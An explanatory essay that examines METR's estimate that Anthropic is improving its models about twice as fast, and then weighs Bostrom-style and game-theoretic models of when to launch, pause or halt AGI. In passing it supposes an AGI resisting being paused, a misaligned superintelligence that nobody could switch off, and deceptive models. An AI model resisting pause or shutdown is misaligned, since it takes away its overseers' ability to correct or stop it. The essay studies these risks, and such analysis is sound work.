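These figures describe activity, whereas METR tried to measure whether the models were improving faster. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed around 15 employees. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member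 had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

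Unreleased models made a big difference to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The faster trend continues when the internal models are included.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4.

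Most of the team settled on "around twice" after considering other evidence, but some members disagreed. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

#### How much of this is due to AI?

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has exactly doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors, such as hiring, probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher still thought hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

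Readers can't check the 80% themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and would even be a good one for someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and also had commercial reasons for secrecy.

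METR's figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that a public document from the company in August put AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

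### Three kinds of speed-up

A claim that AI makes research "ten times faster" can mean at least three things. A *task* speed-up compares how long one job takes with and without AI. A *research labor* speed-up is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. An *overall progress* speed-up compares how quickly models improve with and without AI.

Suppose a researcher works ten hours a day and spends three of them writing code. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes 18 minutes. The same day's work now takes 7.3 hours, and the labor speed-up is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.37.

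Faster researchers still have to share the same chips for their experiments, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, allows for both with a simple formula:

- speed-up of AI research = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45
- speed-up of overall progress = ⅔ × speed-up of AI research + ⅓

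With no extra compute, a labor speed-up of 1.37 makes AI research 1.19 times as fast and overall progress 1.13 times as fast.

| Kind of speed-up | Size in the example |
|---|---|
| Task (writing code) | 10 |
| Research labor | 1.37 |
| AI research | 1.19 |
| Overall progress | 1.13 |

If a researcher spends one hour in eight writing code, AI that makes coding ten times faster speeds up progress by 13%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, progress would be only 14% faster, because the researcher would still spend seven hours on everything else. AI would have to help with that other work to speed up progress much more.

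By the same reasoning, doubling the overall pace of progress would take a large speed-up in labor. Under Redwood Research's formula, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. That figure depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with compute, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research considers exponents for labor between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and this range implies a speed-up of about 4 to 21 times.

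Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar but slightly higher figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A twofold speed-up of overall progress implies that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally, this requires labor to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after months at the new pace the required factor might be around ten. This would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than hiring ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

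In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thinks this matches the figure of ten surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Employees may have been thinking of particular tasks, in which case the labor speed-up could be much smaller.

Anthropic has either badly misjudged this conversion or meant something else by "productivity". In April, it reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research doubted both numbers. It guessed that the labor speed-up at the time was 1.55, and by its formula, a real fourfold speed-up would already have made progress about 1.75 times as fast.

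### Reasons for doubt

Surveys of staff are weak evidence for any of these claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. It objected that the staff survey behind the argument was too small, its answer options too coarse and its questions badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people have trouble judging such things accurately. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the research. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that AI was not yet automating its work, so METR's criticism doesn't support the view that the acceleration is exaggerated. It is a reason to ignore bad surveys, including the October polls, regardless of which conclusion they support.

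*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) looked for evidence from outside AI companies, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. This method avoids relying on what the companies choose to release, but it can't detect what happens inside them, because they keep their best training methods secret. The rate of public discoveries could therefore stay steady even if Anthropic were making rapid progress, and it could rise because of uses of AI other than AI development.

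Agents' work can also need more correction than their test scores suggest. In March, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. In Anthropic's earlier staff study, most employees said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Agents have improved since then. At OpenAI, they generally succeeded at a larger share of researchers' tasks in July than in January, at several levels of difficulty.

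These limits are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can save people time without being able to run the research by itself. People can use it for parts of a job and correct its mistakes. A draft that AI writes in minutes can save a lot of time even if someone has to fix it.

### Is this a runaway loop?

AI progress can run away only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements. METR's data show that progress has sped up, but not yet that it keeps speeding up. Another doubling of the pace without a matching increase in compute would be much stronger evidence of a runaway loop.

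The doubled pace is still a worrying sign. Cotra notes that maintaining it takes more and more help from AI, so if AI is the main reason Anthropic has kept up the pace, AI's contribution has been growing. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. Both extrapolations use only a few months of data, and a jump from 1% to 26% is little evidence of how long the other 74% will take.

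AI does not yet do the most important parts of its own development. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

It is less clear whether a shortage of computing power would limit this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. AI companies also kept adding chips, so nobody has tested whether AI could sustain the acceleration on a fixed number of them. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The model's share of the company's computing power fell by 59% in a week, and researchers immediately used about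 85% of the freed capacity for other models. This suggests that chips are scarce and many experiments are waiting for them, so a shortage would probably hold researchers back.

### What only the companies can observe

A company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Only the company knows when its staff got access, how well the model scores and how much it helps build the next one. METR learned some of this at Anthropic but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through.

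Outsiders can test public models, but these tests are becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, finds that almost all public evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

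OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly, and Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company. These evaluators would need to see the raw data on training efficiency, because the amount of code written and the hours AI agents work can rise enormously while progress hardly changes.

Even AI companies cannot directly observe how fast they would progress without AI. They could estimate it by randomly assigning some projects to teams that work without AI or with an older model, then comparing the results. But this would slow those teams down, and a company in a race has little reason to do that.

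## When is preventing AGI better than accepting the risk?

Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether to build AGI, because their answers also depend on whose lives they count and what they expect rivals to do. Someone who cares only about people alive today may accept a risk of extinction 20 times higher than someone who mainly wants humanity to survive.

Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, makes the fullest case for accepting a large risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence might bring about that improvement, so doing without it is also dangerous.

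### Would a launch lengthen lives?

Bostrom starts by comparing an immediate launch with never launching. An average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence put an end to aging, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. They could then expect another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

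(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is this high because every year of life counts equally in the calculation, which makes 1,400 years worth 35 times as much as 40. Few people think about their lives like that. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the long life is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18 under Bostrom's formulas, and the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

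### How long is it worth waiting?

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research, but people would keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's next model assumes that research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage every year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays as the best for life expectancy, without discounting later years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
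|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths and adds little safety.

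Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, and that discounting rarely makes it very long. But some of his results are very sensitive to discounting. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch now if all years count equally, but to wait 29 years if each year counts 3% less than the last. With the same discounting, launching now is best again if life after the launch is twice as good. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, so it is hard to know which of his results apply.

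#### Pausing before AGI or after it

The pace of safety research may also change. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get help from it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for three and a half months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is still about 26%.

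He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely. In the model, someone who could control the whole schedule would often speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives another reason to pause late, because safety knowledge can go out of date as AI changes. If each step up in capability makes half of it obsolete, only an eighth is still useful after three steps. However, a developer that pauses late is less protected from earlier dangers.

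Scher and colleagues want nearly the opposite, a halt before AI can automate AI research. Much of this disagreement is about takeoff. If developers can reliably stop an AGI from advancing for a year, a late pause probably does more for safety than an early one. But if takeoff lasts only months, or the AGI can resist being paused, there may never be a chance for a late pause. The company that has the AGI would also need a large enough lead over its competitors to pause, and Bostrom thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart.

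### Whose survival counts?

A simplified version of the timing model makes the role of values clearer. It leaves out how long or how good life is after a successful launch, and maximizes only the chance of reaching one.

Let *m* be the yearly risk of dying from something else, *p* the risk at launch, and *k* the rate at which *p* falls. Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of *kp*. It also gives other causes of death more time, which costs *m* × (1 − *p*), since dying beforehand only matters if the launch would have succeeded. It is best to launch when the two are equal:

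kp = m(1 − p), so p = m ÷ (m + k)

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and *k* is 0.1, meaning that the risk falls by about 10% a year.

| Whose survival counts | *m* | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years to live | 0.1 | 50% | None |
| The average person, with 40 years to live | 0.025 | 20% | 9 years |
| A person with 60 years to live | 0.017 | 14% | 12 years |
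| Humanity as a whole | 0.001 | 1% | 39 years |

The AI is equally dangerous and safety research equally fast in every row. The answers differ because an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, while the chance that a war, a pandemic or something else wipes out humanity is much smaller. The 0.1% in the last row is an assumption, but making it ten times smaller would add only 23 years to the wait.

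Waiting 39 years instead of 9 is much better for humanity because it cuts the risk of extinction at launch from 20% to 1%. But it is much worse for most people alive now, since an average living person's chance of living until the launch and surviving it falls from 64% to 37%.

The conflict is sharpest if safety research is slow. If *k* is 0.01, the average person's threshold is 71%. The initial risk of 50% is already below that, so launching immediately would be best for this person, while waiting about 170 years would be best for humanity as a whole.

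The interests of living people also conflict. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and poor people may have more to gain from a richer world. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore favor an earlier launch. But he accepts that many old people would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake.

### Objections to the bet

#### The 97% deal

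A commenter on the paper asked readers to imagine a deal that kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. If the victims are chosen at random, each person faces the same odds as in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction. Most people would find the deal monstrous, and the launch looks even worse because the deal leaves survivors who could have children and keep civilization going.

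Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the share of people who die. He has replied that the calculation shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random might be wrong in ways that allowing technological progress is not, and would leave people with very unequal lives even if it gave them equal chances.

Despite these differences, the deal shows that life expectancy alone is a bad guide to policy. The objection also applies at lower risks, since launching at a 20% risk, the average person's threshold in the example, corresponds to killing one person in five.

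#### Future generations

Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations for other work. This choice largely determines his results. If people who might live in the future count too, extinction is far worse than eight billion early deaths, and the right answer moves toward the last row of the table.

Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the example, an average person has at best a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that chance for later generations could wait about 19 years instead of 9, which would reduce the risk at launch from 20% to about 7%.

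*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this reasoning, arguing that threats to humanity's existence do not have extraordinary moral weight compared with ordinary risks. On this view, governments should judge AI as they judge medicine or housing, mostly by its effects on people who are alive or soon will be. But many living people want humanity to continue after they die, so a policy that served only their health and lifespan would not give them everything they want.

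#### Consent

Bostrom does not discuss whether people would agree to take the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom says that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people want what the model maximizes. If people were asked how large a chance of being killed by AI they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, he expects most would reject the whole idea rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

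*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and has two of the paper's seven authors as affiliates, but the paper says a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result.

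A ban would also affect people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might die before a cure arrives, so consent does not automatically favor a ban. Still, it seems reasonable to ask more of a company that wants to put everyone at risk than of a government that wants to delay a benefit, especially if a majority prefers the delay.

#### Doubtful benefits

Superintelligence might not let people live for 1,400 years, or might do so for only a few. If it extended life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. But the threshold would still be 77% if superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of delivering 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing. Anyone who finds that absurd probably objects to counting all those years equally, not to the estimate of what medicine could achieve.

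Ordinary research, or AI that falls short of superintelligence, might also extend lives. If people could expect another 80 years without superintelligence, *m* would fall to 0.0125. In the simplified example, it would then be best to launch after 15 years, at a risk of 11%. Bostrom agrees that progress against aging would justify a longer delay. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if it became clear that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

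Some outcomes could also be worse than death. For example, a small group that controlled superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else permanently. The models leave out such outcomes, so all their thresholds are too high, even for someone who cares only about living people.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Economists have studied a similar choice but put more emphasis on wealth. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

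A small example, much simpler than Jones's model, shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6 units, and let *c* be consumption compared with today's. Economists might describe the value of a year in either of these ways:

- 6 + ln c, which keeps rising as people get richer
- 7 − 1 ÷ c, which never exceeds 7

Both formulas give 6 today and put the same value on a small raise. They disagree a great deal about the risk of extinction that would be worth taking for a large one:

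| Consumption rises | Acceptable risk with 6 + ln c | Acceptable risk with 7 − 1 ÷ c |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% |

If the second formula is closer to the truth, no amount of wealth justifies a risk above about 14%. People who are already comfortable benefit less from extra wealth and still have a lot to lose, so growth alone is a weak reason for rich countries to take the risk. In related earlier work on health, Jones and Robert Hall argued that as a society gets richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable to people but extra years of life do not, so they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive.

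For the same reason, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. So the economic case for taking a large risk depends on AI lengthening lives, as Bostrom's does.

Nobody has observed how people value a thousand times today's consumption, so the choice of formula is partly guesswork. Jones's planner can also stop running the AI at any time. That may be realistic for AI that stays under human control, but the main fear about a misaligned superintelligence is that nobody could switch it off.

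Growth might make humanity safer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, humanity goes through a dangerous period when it is advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilization but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the chances of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first. This works only if richer societies do spend the money on safety and new technology doesn't create dangers faster than they can respond.

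### Is even a 10% risk too much?

Many people think these calculations are irrelevant because it would be wildly irresponsible to take even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, whatever the benefits. Scher and colleagues take this position. Its advantage is that someone who thinks the risk is between 10% and 90% can reach a decision without a more precise estimate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) also favors precaution, because launching too late causes only finite, recoverable losses. Those losses are recoverable for humanity as a whole, but not for the people who die during the delay.

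A rule against taking a 10% risk also has to account for the risks of not launching. If humanity has a 0.1% chance per year of going extinct from other causes, the total risk is about 4% over 39 years and almost 10% over a century. If an aligned superintelligence could remove most of those dangers, banning it permanently would eventually expose humanity to the kind of risk the rule was meant to avoid. The precautionary argument therefore supports a long halt better than a permanent one. To defend a permanent ban on these grounds, someone would have to believe that the other dangers are tiny, that superintelligence would not reduce them, or that it can never be made safe.

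A badly designed halt could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom describes more than a dozen ways this might happen. Research could move to the military or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a halt on training, so that AI advanced explosively once the halt ended. The agency enforcing the halt could become a tool of oppression, or a short pause could turn into a permanent ban that nobody had chosen.

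Some of these problems come from partial halts, and a strict international agreement could reduce them. But Bostrom thinks strict enforcement makes other problems worse, especially the risks of a permanent halt and global tyranny. A 10% risk may still be unacceptable, but someone who opposes taking it has to compare it with a halt that governments could really carry out, including its failures.

### What if a rival won't wait?

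If one country waits to launch AGI, another may launch first. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the decision as if a single person could make it for the world.

Tan, a finance researcher, first presented a model of this problem in December 2025. Two countries are racing to AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. *V* is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, *D* is the harm that a catastrophe does to each country, *I* is what deployment costs the leader, and *S* is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. The expected results are:

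- Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A catastrophe hurts both countries equally, so *D* disappears when one subtracts the second line from the first:

advantage of going first = (1 − 2S) × π × V − I

Whenever this number is positive, a country will therefore rush if it expects its rival to deploy otherwise, even if both countries would be better off without AGI. Tan calls the cases in which countries rush into an expected loss the *suicide region*.

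For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the chance of safety is 80%. If the AGI is safe, the follower gets nothing. If neither country deploys AGI, both stay at zero. The table shows a country's expected payoff from going first and from letting its rival go first.

| Case | Go first | Let the rival go first | Advantage of going first |
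|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| The catastrophe is twice as bad | −330 | −400 | 70 |
| The follower gets 45% of the benefits | −166 | −164 | −2 |
| Deployment costs 90 | −210 | −200 | −10 |
| The country thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe | −130 | −300 | 170 |

The last case is particularly worrying because a country or company that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to rush, and this reason gets stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their own work this way.

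#### Which unknowns matter in a race?

The severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect the race when both countries think they are equally careful. Its probability does matter, because AGI is a less attractive prize if it probably won't be safe. But in the example, the chance that AGI is safe has to fall from 80% to 10% before the advantage of going first disappears. Even if evidence of danger convinced both countries that they would be better off without AGI, it might not slow either of them down.

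Takeoff speed probably matters most, because it affects how much the follower gets. In a fast takeoff, the leader could become so powerful that the follower gets almost nothing, as Tan assumes. In a slow one, the follower might catch up or buy access to similar technology, so it would have less reason to rush.

Hardware also matters. If AGI needs enormous data centers, deployment costs more, fewer countries can join the race, and each can monitor the others more easily. A country that knows its rival is years away from AGI can spend time on safety. But when AGI is close, good monitoring could backfire, because a country that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

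#### Can countries get out of the race?

Tan's result depends on assuming that somebody will deploy AGI. Tan compares going first with going second, and leaves out the possibility that one country's restraint leads the other to hold back. Tan acknowledges that in an earlier RAND model of the choice before a race starts, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the winner's gain.

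Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, each country either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses and takes full precautions. If both countries pause, neither creates that risk, so the size of the risk matters again.

A simplified version of their model shows how. In this version, the countries are evenly matched, and winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If both countries pause, each has a half chance of winning in the end, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it always comes first, and racing has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*. Racing is better only if *C* is below about 2.3. If losing safely is worth 0.5 instead of 0, both pausing is worth 0.75 to each country, and racing is better only if *C* is below about 0.7.

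Avoiding a catastrophe that destroys a country is surely worth coming second, so by this calculation both countries should pause. They may still not pause, because in many cases a country prefers to pause only if its rival does too. Each then needs good evidence that the other has stopped. The 15% risk is also just an estimate based on surveys, and governments act on the risk they perceive.

The two models therefore suggest different ways for governments to change the incentives. Tan would make developers deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if they deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To fully solve the problem, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would help. He would also have countries agree to share the benefits. In the example, the follower's share would need to be about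 49% for countries to deploy AGI only when it was worth the risk to both of them. A country with a decisive advantage seems unlikely to keep such a promise unless the other could enforce it.

A verified halt by both sides avoids this problem because there is no winner who has to share. Agreeing to a halt would also be easier early on. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing makes sense in more cases when countries are unsure whether they could build superintelligence at all, and Tan expects monitoring to work best while both sides are far from AGI.

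## Can the decision wait for better evidence?

People who can't decide whether to prevent AGI may want to wait until they know more. Waiting makes sense if the evidence is good enough to change their minds and arrives while they can still prevent AGI.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and preventing AGI is worth 0.7. The risk of catastrophe is either 2% or 60%, with equal probability. The average risk is then 31%, so going ahead now is worth 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 from preventing AGI now.

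Knowing the true risk would make the choice easy. If the risk is 2%, going ahead is worth 0.98. If it is 60%, going ahead is worth only 0.40, so prevention is better, at 0.70. If people could find out the risk before choosing, they would get 0.98 half the time and 0.70 the other half, for an average of 0.84, which is much better than either choice today.

The danger is that stopping may become impossible while they wait. If the chance of this is *q*, then:

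value of waiting = ½ × 0.98 + ½ × [(1 − q) × 0.70 + q × 0.40] = 0.84 − 0.15q

If waiting causes no loss, it is better than preventing AGI now unless *q* is above 0.93. But waiting usually causes some loss, since increasingly capable systems can do harm in the meantime. If the loss is 0.05, preventing AGI now is better once *q* exceeds 0.6.

A fast takeoff can push *q* close to 1. In a slow takeoff, people could study the first AGIs for years and still stop before superintelligence. If takeoff lasts only months, the most useful evidence may arrive too late to act on.

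### How good does the evidence have to be?

The example assumes that people learn the true risk for certain, but real studies would sometimes be wrong. If a study correctly identifies the risk as high or low 80% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the estimated risk to about 14%, and an alarming one raises it to about 48%. The table again assumes that waiting causes a loss of 0.05.

| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting | Prevention now wins once *q* exceeds |
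|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.79 − 0.15q | 0.60 |
| 90% of the time | 0.76 − 0.12q | 0.50 |
| 80% of the time | 0.73 − 0.09q | 0.35 |
| 70% of the time | 0.70 − 0.06q | 0.05 |

Evidence that is right 70% of the time is hardly worth waiting for. This is a serious problem if, as Scher and colleagues expect, the hardest alignment failures appear only in systems so capable that we could not recover from a failure. Tests on weaker models would then often give wrong results.

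In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone. He says studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, it was worth delaying the decision from 2023 to 2026, but there is less reason to delay it further, because researchers now have suitable systems to study.

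People also have no reason to wait for this evidence if it could not change their decision. Someone who values prevention at 0.3, perhaps because of all the people who would die without better medicine, would go ahead even at a 60% risk, while someone who values it at 0.99 would refuse a 2% risk.

### Learning during a halt

People could also halt development first and do their research during the halt. They would then lose out if the risk turned out to be 2% but governments failed to lift the halt. If the chance of this failure is *s*, then:

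value of halting and learning = ½ × 0.70 + ½ × [(1 − s) × 0.98 + s × 0.70] = 0.84 − 0.14s

This is almost the same formula as before. If both approaches cost the same and produced equally good evidence, the one that is easier to reverse would be better.

Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt partly because leaders could later decide that a shorter one is enough. But their draft treaty would make the halt difficult to shorten. Every member of the treaty's executive council would have to agree to an amendment, and the council would start with the United States and China, so either country could block an end to the halt. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still attack its data centers as a last resort. These rules make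 it hard to restart the race, but they also make *s* larger.

The two approaches also aren't equally harmful. A halt delays new medicines and other benefits, while continued development exposes people to danger. Research might also slow during a halt, although the treaty would let scientists keep studying existing models.

### How the four unknowns combine

A halt takes time to set up, so governments have to decide well before they need it:

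time left to decide = time until a halt would no longer work − time needed to set it up

A halt can no longer work once takeoff is over or chips have spread too far for inspectors to track. The table assumes that governments need two years to set up a halt and, generously, that they could still stop a takeoff on its last day.

| AGI arrives in | Takeoff lasts | Inspectors can track chips for | Time left to decide |
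|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| 10 years | 6 months | 15 years | 8.5 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 6 months | 15 years | 6 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 15 years | None |
| 10 years | 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Short timelines are much more dangerous when takeoff is fast. If AGI is two years away, a slow takeoff leaves governments five years to decide, but a fast one leaves only six months. In the last row, AGI is far off and takeoff is slow, but governments still have only two years because they are about to lose track of the chips. The less hardware AGI needs, the sooner this happens, since inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips.

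How dangerous AGI is does not change these deadlines, but it determines how bad it would be to miss one.

Nobody knows which row describes the real world, so governments can't calculate their deadline, but they can prepare. If preparing laws, inspectors and a draft treaty in advance cuts the setup time from two years to six months, governments gain 18 months in every row, including the one where it would otherwise be too late. Slowing AI development by 18 months would be much harder.

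### Would a pause create a hardware overhang?

One argument against pausing is that chips would pile up in the meantime, creating a stock known as a hardware overhang. An AGI built today could run only on today's chips. After a ten-year pause, more people would have more and better chips, and developers could run far more copies of a new AGI at once. That would make takeoff faster and global coordination harder. People who worry about an overhang would rather get AGI early, while chips are scarce.

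In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes replies that the overhang already exists. He thinks a single gaming computer from 2023 could probably run an AGI, and around 130,000 of the graphics cards he has in mind had already been sold when he wrote, mostly to individuals. If he is right, a pause would add to an overhang that is already large.

His reply does little to strengthen the case for a halt. If AGI can run on a gaming computer, governments could control it only with extreme surveillance once the method was known. Byrnes doubts that the biggest companies would use their larger and smarter AGIs to protect everyone from careless users. He points out that many clever people and powerful institutions have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

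If Byrnes is wrong and AGI needs a data center, a pause could create a dangerous overhang, but governments could prevent the overhang by limiting chip production. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause that stops training but lets companies keep buying chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan leaves a similar danger, because it lets existing chips keep running and a country that broke the treaty might build superintelligence before others could react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. As a compromise, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's monitored chips. They could also require chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their licenses.

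### Would the warning come in time?

Several proposals would have governments watch for signs of danger, prepare, and do more as the evidence gets stronger, rather than halt AGI development immediately or simply wait.

#### Triggers for reassessment

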